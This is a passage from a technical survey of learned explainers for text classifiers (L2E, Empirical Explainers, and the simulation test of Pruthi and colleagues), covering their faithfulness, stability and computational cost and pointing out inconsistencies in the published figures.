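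The definition of the neutral class affects how much noise the labels remove. Suppose a second run of LIME gives "great" 0.8 instead of 0.9 and "is" 0.01 instead of −0.01. The label of "great" stays the same, as the authors intend. If the neutral class contains only exact zeros, the label of "is" flips from negative to positive, whereas a wide neutral band around zero would label both scores neutral.

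### Three classifiers and six teachers

Situ and colleagues explain the predictions of three task models. BERT classifies AG News items with 92.6% accuracy. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classifies SST sentences as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. ALBERT, another variant, judges whether sentences in the CoLA dataset are grammatical, with 74% accuracy. The texts in the three datasets average 38, 17 and 8 words, respectively.

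Besides LIME, the teachers are:

- Occlusion, which masks one token at a time and records the change in the task model's loss;
- Gradient, which multiplies the plain gradient by the token's embedding;
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens;
- Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with the weights that yield Shapley values;
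- Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences from randomly chosen reference texts back through the network.

The student is a Transformer with four layers, while BERT has twelve. Situ and colleagues trained each student from three random starts and averaged the results.

They measure faithfulness in two ways. For agreement, they give the task model only the words an explainer chose and check whether it predicts the same label as it did from the full text. They also mask the chosen words and measure the drop in the label's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, on 100 random texts from each dataset. For one news item about Novell and Microsoft, BERT gave the topic "Sci/Tech" a probability of 99%. Masking the student's words lowered it to 0.7%, a log-odds drop of about 9.5, while masking a competitor's words lowered it to 14%, a drop of 6.4.

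The table gives results for students that learned the five labels. Each cell has the teacher's result first and the student's second. IoU (intersection over union) measures stability, and higher is better in every column.

| Teacher | Agreement, News (%) | Agreement, SST (%) | Log-odds drop, News | Log-odds drop, SST | IoU, News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99 → 98 | 84 → 82 | 11.06 → 11.31 | 5.70 → 5.26 | 8.61 → 13.89 |
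| Occlusion | 81 → 84 | 89 → 90 | 3.69 → 6.82 | 5.04 → 4.79 | 10.82 → 13.94 |
| Gradient | 87 → 94 | 71 → 70 | 2.69 → 6.59 | 5.29 → 6.47 | 9.02 → 14.38 |
| LRP | 85 → 86 | 83 → 85 | 1.87 → 2.09 | 4.48 → 3.68 | 13.84 → 14.67 |
| Kernel SHAP | 70 → 90 | 23 → 70 | 4.33 → 3.24 | 0.22 → 2.81 | 5.75 → 9.15 |
| Deep SHAP | 81 → 82 | 70 → 73 | 1.16 → 2.25 | 4.82 → 7.61 | 7.22 → 10.05 |
| Random words | 43.6 | 45.8 | 0.57 | 1.93 | 11.0 |

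### Faithfulness: close to a good teacher, better than a bad one

With LIME, the strongest teacher on News, the student scores a point or two lower than its teacher on agreement and about the same on log-odds. The large gains come where the teacher is weak. On SST, DistilBERT predicted the original label from the words Kernel SHAP selected for only 23% of sentences, compared with 70% for the words its student selected. With ranking, agreement rose from 34% to 70%. A student can improve on its teacher because it learns from thousands of explanations and averages out errors that differ from text to text, as explained in a later section.

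Situ and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP failed on SST because 1,000 samples per sentence were too few. That seems doubtful, because the same number gave 70% on News, where the texts are twice as long and should need more samples. Noise alone should also lower the teacher's score only to that of random words, 45.8%, but it scored 23%. Something else probably went wrong with that teacher. If so, the rise to 70% is partly a recovery from a fault that a user would want to find and fix.

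Ranking students do worse. On News and SST, eight of the twelve agree with the task model less often than their teachers do, and nine have a smaller log-odds drop. With LRP on SST, agreement falls from 95% to 83%. With LIME on SST, the log-odds drop shrinks from 5.01 to 2.93, and the margins the paper gives around these averages don't overlap. The paper describes the log-odds results as similar to those for labelling, but the table in its appendix doesn't support this. The claim of comparable faithfulness therefore holds reasonably well for the five labels but poorly for ranks.

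The log-odds test was uninformative on CoLA, where no teacher or student did significantly better than random masking. Masking random words lowered the log-odds by 1.92, while masking the words chosen by LIME or its student lowered them by 1.41. Situ and colleagues attribute this to the short sentences. The task may matter as much, since masking almost any word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Agreement on CoLA is also uninformative, at least with ranking, where every method scored between 63% and 67% and random words scored 65%.

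Comparisons between teachers need extra caution, since a test that masks words may reward methods that do the same. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, compared three attribution methods on a sentiment classifier and could make any of the three come first by choosing whether the test deleted words, replaced them with likely alternatives or replaced them with padding. LIME's lead on News may owe something to this. The comparison of a student with its own teacher suffers less, because the student imitates whatever advantage the teacher has. (Other researchers later re-tested L2E in their paper on UNIREX, a system that a later section covers.)

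### Stability: what the overlap counts

To measure stability, Situ and colleagues find the three test texts most similar to each test text $x$, using the cosine similarity of representations from a general-purpose BERT. They then compare the marked words:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(x) = \frac{1}{|N(x)|} \sum_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\sum_{\ell} |v_x^{\ell} \cap v_{x'}^{\ell}|}{\sum_{\ell} |v_x^{\ell} \cup v_{x'}^{\ell}|},$$

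where $N(x)$ is the set of similar texts and $v_x^{\ell}$ the set of words in $x$ with label $\ell$, leaving out neutral. If an explainer marks "great" and "acting" in one review and "great" and "script" in another, the two explanations share one word out of three, for an IoU of a third. The published figures appear to be percentages.

Students had higher IoU than their teachers in 33 of 36 comparisons. With LIME on News, training with the ranking loss raised IoU from 8.24 to 12.44. The clearest failure was Deep SHAP on SST with the ranking loss, where IoU fell from 2.87 to 1.43, well below the 3.74 for random words. Kernel SHAP's students also scored slightly lower than their teacher on CoLA with both loss functions. Students did worse in the same three comparisons when Situ and colleagues instead chose similar texts by shared word sequences.

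The last row of the table shows a problem with the measure, since random marking has an IoU of 11.0 on News, higher than five of the six teachers. This is probably because random marks often fall on words such as "the", which similar texts share and a good teacher ignores. Situ and colleagues found some evidence for this in film reviews with human-marked rationales, where removing common function words cut the overlap between the rationales of similar reviews from 5.83 to 3.06. With those words removed, LIME's student still scored higher than LIME (1.97 against 0.93), but Occlusion's student had almost no lead left over Occlusion (2.48 against 2.46).

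The measure also gives an explainer no credit for consistently marking synonyms, such as "great" in one review and "superb" in its neighbour. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) avoids both difficulties by inserting the same word into five similar texts and measuring how much the word's score varies. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this test, which is that one method's scores varied little partly because they were so small.

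### Speed, and the bill for the labels

The film reviews average 666 words and take the longest to explain. On an NVIDIA K80 graphics card, the L2E student took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.7 for Gradient, 1.48 for LRP, 90 for LIME, 131 for Occlusion, 649 for Kernel SHAP and 1,135 for Deep SHAP. The student is about five times as fast as Gradient, the fastest teacher, 600 times as fast as LIME and 7,600 times as fast as Deep SHAP.

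The abstract of *Learning to Explain* gives a speedup of up to $7.5 \times 10^4$, about ten times the figure for the film reviews. The other timings don't support this. The largest ratio in the appendix is about 13,000, for Kernel SHAP on News, which takes 129 seconds against the student's 0.01. Even if the student's time was rounded up from 0.005 seconds, the ratio would be only about 26,000. On SST and CoLA the largest ratios are around 2,000. The exponent is probably a misprint for 3, which would match the film reviews almost exactly.

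These ratios leave out the time needed to create the training labels, since the teacher first has to explain every training text. News has 108,000 training texts. If the timings are seconds per text, LIME at 1.97 seconds would take 59 hours on one card, and Kernel SHAP would take more than five months. L2E therefore saves computation only for a user who wants more explanations than there are training texts. A smaller training set would lower that number (SST has 6,920 texts), but Situ and colleagues didn't test how small the set could be.

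The student also needs new teacher explanations and further training when the task model changes. In the follow-up, Situ, Maruf and colleagues trained DistilBERT on ten kinds of Amazon review in turn and updated the student after each. To preserve the student's performance on earlier kinds, they mixed some of the old reviews into its training data. With LRP as teacher, masking the words the student selected after the tenth kind lowered the log-odds by 3.98 when they recomputed the explanations of the old reviews, and by 3.63 when they reused the earlier ones. Each explanation took 0.004 seconds, compared with 0.9 for LIME with 1,000 samples.

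### A test against human rationales

A task model may not use the words that people mark, so Situ and colleagues try to train a classifier that has to use them. They train it on each film review twice, once complete with its real label and once with the human rationale masked and the label "neutral". A classifier that predicts "neutral" when those words are masked should depend on them.

Only the altered reviews contain mask tokens, so the classifier could learn to predict "neutral" whenever mask tokens appear, whichever words they replaced. Adding reviews with other words masked and the original label kept would have prevented this. Occlusion also uses mask tokens, so it may partly measure the classifier's reaction to them.

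The results are also odd. For positive reviews, Occlusion found 42% of the words people had marked (its recall), and its student found 92%. Precision, the share of an explainer's words that people had also marked, only rose from 9% to 10%. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of words an explainer marked to words people marked, which is 4.7 for the teacher and 9.2 for the student. The student therefore seems to have marked about twice as many words as the teacher, yet the paper describes choosing equal numbers for both. Its appendix plots precision against recall for the positive reviews but gives no word counts, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

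*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that people marked 56 of 835 tokens on average, or 7%, in the same collection of reviews. On that basis, the teacher marked roughly 30% of each review and the student 60%. Marking tokens at random would give a precision of about 7%, so neither explainer was much more precise than chance. The Gradient and Deep SHAP students show the same pattern, with recall more than doubling and precision rising by two percentage points. With LIME, recall rose from 39% to 45% and precision fell from 12% to 11%. The test gives little reason to think that students find the right words better than their teachers do.

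### When the task model treats similar texts differently

The stability requirement comes from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Its measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input and takes the largest ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted label. L2E's IoU doesn't require the predicted labels to match. If the task model classifies one of two similar reviews as positive and the other as negative, a teacher that correctly explains the difference gets a lower score.

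Requiring the same label wouldn't be enough either. As Ju and colleagues note, a two-class model that reasoned at random would still give two texts the same label half the time. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits first on its second feature. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other, go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features. A correct explainer should then return different explanations.

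The same can happen with text. Suppose a hypothetical classifier relies on a review's numerical rating if there is one and on the adjectives otherwise. The faithful explanation marks "9/10" in "9/10, a great movie" and "great" in "a great movie", so the explanations of the two reviews have an IoU of zero. A student that marks "great" in both has a perfect IoU but is wrong about the first review. If ratings are common in the training data, the student can learn the pattern from the teacher's labels, but if they are rare, it will probably treat the first review like any other. This matters because people often want explanations to reveal rare behaviour.

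Some instability does come from the teacher. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) found that tiny changes to the input could drastically alter LIME's and SHAP's explanations even when the model they explained was robust. Removing such instability is an improvement. But removing noise from random sampling can't account for all of L2E's results, because Occlusion, Gradient and LRP draw no random samples and their students were also more stable. Those students must be smoothing over differences between texts that appear in the teacher's explanations every time it runs.

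In L2E's results, this smoothing seems to help in some cases and hurt in others. With Gradient as the teacher, on News with the five labels, IoU rose from 9.02 to 14.38 and the log-odds drop rose from 2.69 to 6.59. Many of the differences that the student smoothed out were presumably quirks of the gradient. With LRP as the teacher, on SST with ranking, the student was more stable but less faithful, as IoU rose from 1.13 to 7.75 while the log-odds drop fell from 4.41 to 2.64 and agreement fell by 12 points. The follow-up shows a similar trade-off between teachers, with LIME more faithful but less stable than LRP. Situ, Maruf and colleagues note in a footnote that the stability of an unfaithful explanation is irrelevant.

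A better measure would compare changes in the explanation with changes in the task model. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, propose one. Write $e_x$ for the explanation of input $x$ and $\mathcal{L}_x$ for the task model's internal representation of it. Their relative representation stability is

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\|_p}{\max\left( \left\| (\mathcal{L}_x - \mathcal{L}_{x'})/\mathcal{L}_x \right\|_p,\ \epsilon \right)},$$

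where $x'$ ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted label, $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of a change and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A high value means instability. A large change in the explanation is now excusable if the model's representation changed a lot as well. In their tests on three datasets of personal records, the most stable method was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

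Even this measure can't detect an explainer that is too stable, because one that returned the same scores for every input would have a numerator of zero and a perfect result. Atanasova and colleagues use a test that doesn't have this flaw. For many pairs of texts, they compute the distance between the task model's activations and the distance between the explanations, then take the rank correlation between the two. An explainer does well only if its explanations differ more where the model's processing differs more. On this test, a student that removed only scatter should score higher than its teacher, and one that smoothed away real differences should score lower. Situ and colleagues cite the study but don't run the test on L2E.

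## Empirical Explainers: predicting integrated gradients in one pass

Schwarzenberg and colleagues trained four students to predict the teacher's actual scores, whereas L2E's students learned only ranks or coarse labels. They trained two on integrated gradients and two on sampled Shapley values, and call all four Empirical Explainers. They compared each one with a simpler way to save computation, running the teacher with fewer samples.

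They want to reduce energy use. In their example, training a classifier on 100,000 texts for ten epochs takes a million forward and a million backward passes. Integrated gradients with 20 steps needs the same number of passes to produce 50,000 explanations, while Shapley sampling with 20 random orders needs that many to explain only 195 texts of 512 tokens. They think European data protection law may come to require systems to explain every output. Such a system would soon use more computation for explanations than for training and prediction together.

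### Accuracy against cost

Write $E(x)$ for the teacher's scores on text $x$, $e(x)$ for the student's, and $D$ for a distance between the two that lies between 0 and 1. The best student, by their definition, minimises the average over all texts of

$$\alpha\, D\bigl(E(x), e(x)\bigr) + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{cost}(e(x))}{\mathrm{cost}(E(x))}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where the cost can be a count of model passes. Using the teacher itself gives a distance of 0 and a cost ratio of 1, so it scores $\beta$. A student that takes one pass against the teacher's 40 scores $\alpha D + \beta/40$. With equal weights, it beats the teacher at any distance below 0.975, which would let in almost any student. A student at a distance of 0.01 wins unless $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.99. The formula therefore describes the trade-off but leaves the decision to whoever picks $\alpha$.

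Schwarzenberg and colleagues don't optimise this formula directly. They fix the cost by design, at one pass through a network about the size of the task model, and train for accuracy alone with the squared error

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(E(x)_i - e(x)_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $T$ is the length to which they pad every text.

Each student starts as a copy of the task model's fine-tuned encoder, the layers that turn tokens into internal representations. A new output layer, which gives one score per position, replaces the layer that returned class probabilities. The student receives only the tokens, whereas L2E's students also receive the predicted label. The target scores always explain the class that the task model rates highest, so the student has to infer that class from the tokens. The copied encoder presumably makes this easy, since it was already trained to predict that class.

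The padding makes the size of the errors hard to judge. News items average 38 words, but the news student's inputs have 512 positions, so most positions are padding. The teacher's baseline input replaces ordinary tokens with padding and leaves existing padding unchanged, so integrated gradients returns exactly zero wherever the input was already padding. Most positions in the news student's training loss therefore have a target of zero. The paper doesn't specify whether its published errors include these positions.

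### The same teacher with fewer samples

The target for each test text is the teacher's output with 20 samples, or 25 for the news classifier, where integrated gradients converged more slowly. A sample is one step along the path for integrated gradients and one random order of the tokens for Shapley values. Schwarzenberg and colleagues reran each teacher with every smaller number of samples and computed its mean squared distance from the target. The crossing point is the smallest number of samples at which the teacher is closer to the target than the student is.

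| Task model | Dataset and task | Teacher | Samples in target | Teacher comes closer at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | Integrated gradients | 20 | 6 steps |
| RoBERTa | AG News, topic of news items | Integrated gradients | 25 | 18 steps |
| XLNet | SNLI, whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Shapley sampling | 20 | 11 orders |
| ELECTRA (small) | PAWS, whether two sentences are paraphrases | Shapley sampling | 20 | not by 19 orders |

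All four students did better than a teacher with a few samples, although the advantage on IMDB is modest. To match the student there, the teacher needs more than 5 steps. The paper counts this as 10 passes, but that is the figure for five steps, and six take 12. On SNLI the teacher needs more than 10 orders. For texts of 100 tokens, the paper says the student uses 0.9% of the compute of 11 orders, but 11 orders take 1,100 passes and the student takes one, which is 0.09%.

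The shortened teacher may be a weak baseline when it has very few steps, although Schwarzenberg and colleagues call it the strongest they can think of. With a single step, integrated gradients gave both words in the two-word example from the first section a score of zero. An explainer that returned zero for every token would do equally well there without any computation. Its squared error might also be small in a long review, where most words hardly matter. The paper doesn't report that error, so it is hard to tell how much of the students' accuracy comes from learning which words matter.

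The comparison also measures how closely the student matches one teacher, but doesn't directly test whether its explanations are faithful to the task model. Teachers can differ greatly. In *THERMOSTAT*, a collection of precomputed attribution scores, Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021) compared LIME with integrated gradients on a BERT classifier for IMDB. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.026, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none. A student could therefore copy integrated gradients perfectly on this classifier and still rank the words almost independently of LIME.

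### What a crossing means for Shapley values

A sampled Shapley score is the mean of $s$ estimates, one from each random order. If a single estimate has variance $v$ and the draws are independent, the mean has an expected squared error of $v/s$. A student with squared error $\varepsilon$ is therefore better than $s$ orders whenever

$$\varepsilon < \frac{v}{s}.$$

This is not biased in either direction, even though the target in the experiment is itself a sampled estimate. The target uses 20 orders, so it has a random error with variance $v/20$. The student's prediction on a test text is independent of that error, so its expected squared distance from the target is $\varepsilon + v/20$. For a fresh run of $s$ orders, the expected squared distance is $v/s + v/20$. The $v/20$ term appears in both distances and cancels when they are compared.

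The cancellation requires the shorter run to use fresh orders. If it reused the first $s$ of the target's orders, its distance would be only $v/s - v/20$, which is $v/380$ at 19 orders. A student's distance is at least $v/20$, so no student could be expected to beat such a run. The student on PAWS did beat 19 orders, so the shorter runs there almost certainly used fresh ones.

On SNLI, then, the student's squared error is between $v/11$ and $v/10$, about twice that of the 20-order target. On PAWS it is below $v/19$, so the student is at least about as accurate as its training labels.

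In the two-word example, one order gives "great" a score of either 1 or 0, a variance of 0.25 around the exact score of 0.5. Averaging ten orders reduces the variance to 0.025, a typical error of 0.16. A student that always returned 0.4 would have a squared error of 0.01, or $v/25$, which is lower than the average squared error of any run of fewer than 25 orders.

The crossing point therefore depends on the teacher's variance as much as on the student. A later crossing on PAWS than on SNLI doesn't show that the PAWS student is more accurate, since its teacher may be noisier. A sampling scheme that halved $v$ would halve the crossing point, unless the cleaner labels improved the student too. Schwarzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient Shapley estimators exist and that they didn't test them.

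Even at equal average error, the teacher has an advantage over the student, because the spread of its estimates across orders indicates how far their mean is likely to be off on a given text. Using more orders also reduces the error. The student gives the same answer every time, with no indication of whether it is wrong on that text.

### Why the steps of integrated gradients are different

Integrated gradients has no such variance, because its steps are the same on every run. Its error comes from replacing an integral with a sum. Write $g(\alpha)$ for the quantity being summed at the point $\alpha$ on the path. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, derive an approximate upper bound on the error,

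$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\bigl|g'(\alpha_k)\bigr|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2 .$$

With $s$ equal steps, each gap is $1/s$, and the bound becomes about $1/(2s)$ times the average of $|g'|$. The squared error then falls as $1/s^2$, compared with $1/s$ for random draws.

Their measurements on an image classifier fit this fairly well. They compared the sum of the scores with the change in output that it should equal. The gap was 71% of that change at 16 steps, 37% at 32, 17% at 64 and 7% at 128. Each doubling divided the gap by between 1.9 and 2.5, while random sampling would divide a typical error by about 1.4. (Errors of opposite sign partly cancel in such a sum, so the scores of individual pixels may be further off.)

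In the two-word example, $s$ steps give each word a score of $0.5 - 1/(2s)$, which is 0.4 for five steps and 0.475 for 20. Every review with this structure has the same error, so a student trained on 20-step labels learns 0.475, and more training texts don't help. The choice of target also affects the crossing. Five steps miss the 20-step target by 0.075 but miss the exact score by 0.1. A target computed with few steps therefore makes the shortened teacher look better than it is, so the six-step crossing on IMDB may understate the student's advantage.

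It is doubtful that 20 steps are enough. Twenty is at the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient, and the Empirical Explainers paper reports no check that the scores sum to the correct total. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient for an older image network when compared with 300. Language models can need more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settles on 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for a Qwen model. Using that many steps to produce the labels would take 25 to 50 times as many passes per text.

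On IMDB, integrated gradients approached its 20-step target quickly. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suggest saturation as a possible reason, citing *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020), which studied three image classifiers. On average, the classifiers' output completed 90% of its change within the first 28% to 49% of the path and stayed nearly flat afterwards. Yet the scores accumulated on the flat part were 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as those from the steep part. If the BERT classifier behaves similarly, and its gradient changes slowly on the flat part, a few steps would capture most of the total.

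Miglani and colleagues also found that scores from the steep part of the path alone were more faithful than the full scores when they deleted pixels, and less sensitive to small changes in the image. Fast convergence may therefore have a drawback, since the sum may be settling quickly on a quantity dominated by the less informative part of the path. Neither paper tested this on text.

### How many explanations pay for the labels

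Schwarzenberg and colleagues write that running the teachers soon takes more computation than training a student. They count only the training, which took less than seven hours for each student. They leave out the time the teacher needs to produce the labels, which they report separately in an appendix.

Let $n$ be the number of labelled texts, $c_T$ and $c_S$ the time per explanation for teacher and student, and $t$ the training time. The student has saved time after

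$$N = \frac{n\,c_T + t}{c_T - c_S}$$

explanations. As with L2E, $N$ is always larger than $n$.

For the IMDB classifier, the teacher took 7 hours and 17 minutes to explain 25,000 test reviews and the student took 7 minutes and 14 seconds, a saving of about 1.03 seconds per explanation. Labelling took 6 hours and 22 minutes and training just under 4 hours, so the break-even point is roughly 36,000 explanations, or 14,000 if only training is counted. Labelling matters much more for SNLI, where it took over 600 hours. Including it raises the break-even point from about 1,450 explanations to roughly 125,000.

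| Dataset | Labelling | Training | Saved per explanation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.4 hours | under 4 hours | 1.03 s | 36,000 |
| AG News | over 31 hours | under 2.25 hours | 1.04 s | 115,000 |
| SNLI | over 600 hours | under 7 hours | 17.4 s | 125,000 |
| PAWS | over 126 hours | under 1 hour | 8.1 s | 57,000 |

The test sets contain between 7,600 and 25,000 texts, so none of the students saved as much computation during the experiments as its training required. Any of these break-even points would be small for a search engine or a moderation system that handles millions of texts, but a researcher who wants to explain one test set would use less computation with the teacher.

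These figures still overstate the student's advantage, because they compare it with a more accurate teacher. A user who accepts the student's accuracy could run the shortened teacher instead. On IMDB, six steps should take about 0.31 seconds, which cuts the saving to 0.30 seconds and raises the break-even point to about 125,000. On SNLI, 11 orders would raise it to about 230,000.

The timings aren't a fair comparison, as Schwarzenberg and colleagues point out, because they ran the teachers on one text at a time and the students on batches. On SNLI, the teacher took almost 1,400 times as long as the student, but it needed only 380 and 700 passes for two examples printed in the paper. If those examples are typical, batching probably accounts for a factor of two to four in the speedup.

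If the teacher were three times as fast, the IMDB figure would rise from 36,000 to about 66,000, because the student would take just as long to train but save less time. The SNLI figure would barely change, since producing the labels takes up nearly all of the time and would speed up too. Differences in hardware also make some of the timings harder to compare. Teacher and student used the same kind of graphics card on the IMDB and SNLI test sets, but the student ran on a newer kind than the teacher on AG News and PAWS.

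The paper is also inconsistent about the number of steps on IMDB. The main text and plots use 20, but the appendix gives 25 for the same time of 7 hours and 17 minutes. An earlier version by Schwarzenberg and colleagues reported that time for 20 steps, so 25 is probably a mistake. The 36,000 figure is unaffected because it uses measured times, but the estimate for six steps would be nearer 160,000 if 25 were correct.

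Shared labels could save much of this computation. Feldhus and colleagues spent more than 10,000 GPU hours building a public collection of over 200,000 explanations. But each set of scores explains one particular classifier, so it is no use for a new one. The collection also mostly covers test sets, and a student trained on those scores could no longer be evaluated on the texts researchers normally use.

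### "Tormented" and "running"

The students can do more than recognise emotional words. In one film review, integrated gradients and the student both give most of the weight to "It's overall pretty good", even though the review also contains "favorites" and "irritated", which look like obvious evidence.

The student fails on another review that the classifier labels positive, giving "tormented" a strongly negative score although integrated gradients doesn't highlight the word. On an SNLI pair that XLNet labels a contradiction, the student gives "running" a negative score, but the teacher gives it a positive one.

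Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the students have learned global priors, general expectations about words that sometimes override the input text. People who write contradictions for SNLI sometimes just replace the verb, such as changing "surfing" to "sunbathing". A verb that appears in both sentences may therefore be a sign of agreement in the training data. In the failed example, one sentence has "running" and the other has "runs", so the student may have treated the verb as evidence against a contradiction. Schwarzenberg and colleagues call this explanation "rather speculative".

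The squared-error loss makes it plausible. When a student can't tell two situations apart, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the teacher's scores in both. If "tormented" counts against a positive label with a score of −0.5 in nine similar reviews and scores 0 in the tenth, the best single prediction is −0.45, which is off by 0.05 in the nine reviews and by 0.45 in the tenth. The loss therefore pulls predictions for unusual cases towards the usual score.

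The teacher's and student's scores for about 50,000 test texts are public, so one could test the conjecture by computing the teacher's average score for each word and checking whether the student's errors lean towards it. Two examples alone can't show how common the problem is. "Running" may not be a clear error, because its target is an average over 20 random orders, and the sign of a near-zero score could change with another 20. Random variation can't explain the error on "tormented", because integrated gradients involves no random draws.

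Some of the student's errors might be detectable without running the teacher. Both teachers' scores should add up to the change in the task model's output between the baseline and the real text, apart from the error integrated gradients introduces by using a finite number of steps. The student's scores may not add up to this change, but checking them takes only two forward passes through the task model. A large error in one word's score would make the total wrong unless other errors offset it, so the system could send texts with wrong totals to the teacher. The paper doesn't try this, and it advises against using Empirical Explainers where explanations need guaranteed properties.

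Schwarzenberg and colleagues tested the students only on in-domain data, meaning new texts from the training datasets. A learned prior should cause the largest errors on other data, where words may play different roles, so the published errors are probably a best case. The researchers see two ways to improve the students. The first is to train them on additional unlabelled text, including text from new domains, since the task model and the teacher supply the labels. The second is to give the student the task model's gradient on each new text as an additional input. This would make the student somewhat slower, but it would no longer have to infer from the words alone how the task model had processed them.

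## Which attribution method is the best teacher: a test with student classifiers

L2E and the Empirical Explainers show that a network can copy an attribution method, but they don't show which method is most worth copying. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares seven methods by how much a second classifier, the student, learns from them. If the words a method marks show how a task model decides, a student trained with those marks should predict that model's decisions on new texts better.

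Their analogy is graduate admissions. An applicant who reads past applications and the committee's decisions can guess roughly what the committee wants. Good explanations of those decisions would improve the guess, but an explanation like "We received far too many applications" would not.

### Marks during training only

The student classifier trains on texts labelled with the task model's predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. (Pruthi and colleagues call the task model the teacher, a word better kept for the attribution method.) Write $f$ for the task model and $f_S$ for the student. The student's simulation accuracy is the share of unseen texts on which the two agree:

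$$A(f_S, f) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f(x)\}\bigr].$$

Another student trains on the same texts and labels, but with the important tokens marked. The difference in accuracy between the two students measures how much the marks help.

Neither student sees marks on the test texts. If they did, a useless explainer could reveal the answer by marking the first tenth of every positive text and the second tenth of every negative one, much as L2X's selector encoded digits in single pixels. Sensible marks can also reveal the answer. Because the test texts are unmarked, marks can help a student only by teaching it something during training that applies to other texts.

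An explanation that listed all the task model's weights would let a student simulate the model perfectly. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues accept only subsets of tokens as explanations and use students of several architectures.

The marks enter training in one of two ways. Attention guidance adds a penalty to the student's loss,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\alpha_{\text{marks}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{student}}\bigr),$$

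where $\alpha_{\text{marks}}$ spreads its weight evenly over the marked tokens, with almost none elsewhere, and $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ is the student's own attention. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the two distributions move apart. (The paper prints the penalty with a minus sign, which would push the student's attention away from the marks, so this is presumably a slip.)

The other way is joint tagging, in which the student predicts both the label $y_i$ and the marks $e_i$ of each text $x_i$. Its loss is

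$$-\sum_i \bigl[\log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i; \phi, \theta)\bigr],$$

where both tasks share the parameters $\theta$ and only the tagging layer uses $\phi$. The tagging half is a rationale extractor trained on pseudo-labels, like the tagger in FRESH. Pruthi and colleagues use it only as a training aid, however, and don't report how well it tags.

They first tried attention guidance and joint tagging on film reviews that people had labelled and marked. With 600 reviews, attention guidance raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, and with 1,200 from 81.1% to 84.0%. Joint tagging didn't help with 600 reviews but added 1.4 points with 1,200. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly deleted more of the human marks (a correlation of −0.72), so the test is at least crudely sensitive to the quality of the marks.

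### Seven methods on film reviews

In the main comparison, the task model is a BERT classifier that labels 93.5% of IMDB reviews correctly. The attribution methods are LIME, integrated gradients, attention, DeepLIFT, the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the token's embedding, and layer conductance, which scores the neurons of one layer (here the first) and combines those scores into token scores. Each method marks 10% of the tokens in every review, so none can gain an advantage by marking more.

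The students are two sizes of BERT and two BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence. The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for three combinations of student and training, with the number of training reviews. The last column shows the average gain over unmarked training across all eight results for the two BERT students.

| Marks from | BERT-base, guidance, 1,000 | BERT-base, guidance, 2,000 | BERT-base, tagging, 4,000 | BERT-base, tagging, 8,000 | BiLSTM, tagging, 4,000 | Average gain, BERT students |
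|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 71.1 | – |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 75.8 | −0.1 |
| Position code for the label | 82.8 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 77.4 | −2.2 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradient × embedding | 91.7 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 94.5 | 77.0 | 0.2 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 77.1 | 0.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 93.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 0.4 |
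| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 93.5 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 79.5 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 0.9 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 78.1 | 2.0 |

Attention and integrated gradients helped most, while LIME and the plain gradients hardly helped the BERT students. A gain of a point or two is substantial because it would otherwise take many more training texts. The BERT-base student did better with 1,000 reviews marked by attention (93.9%) than with 4,000 unmarked ones (93.6%). Marks from integrated gradients helped about as much as doubling the data, since 1,000 marked reviews matched 2,000 unmarked ones and 2,000 matched 4,000.

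Marks can also become less useful as the amount of training data grows. In a separate experiment on question answering, where the task model produced its own explanations, the best way of using them added 7.9 points of F1 with 250 training examples but only 0.6 with 16,000.

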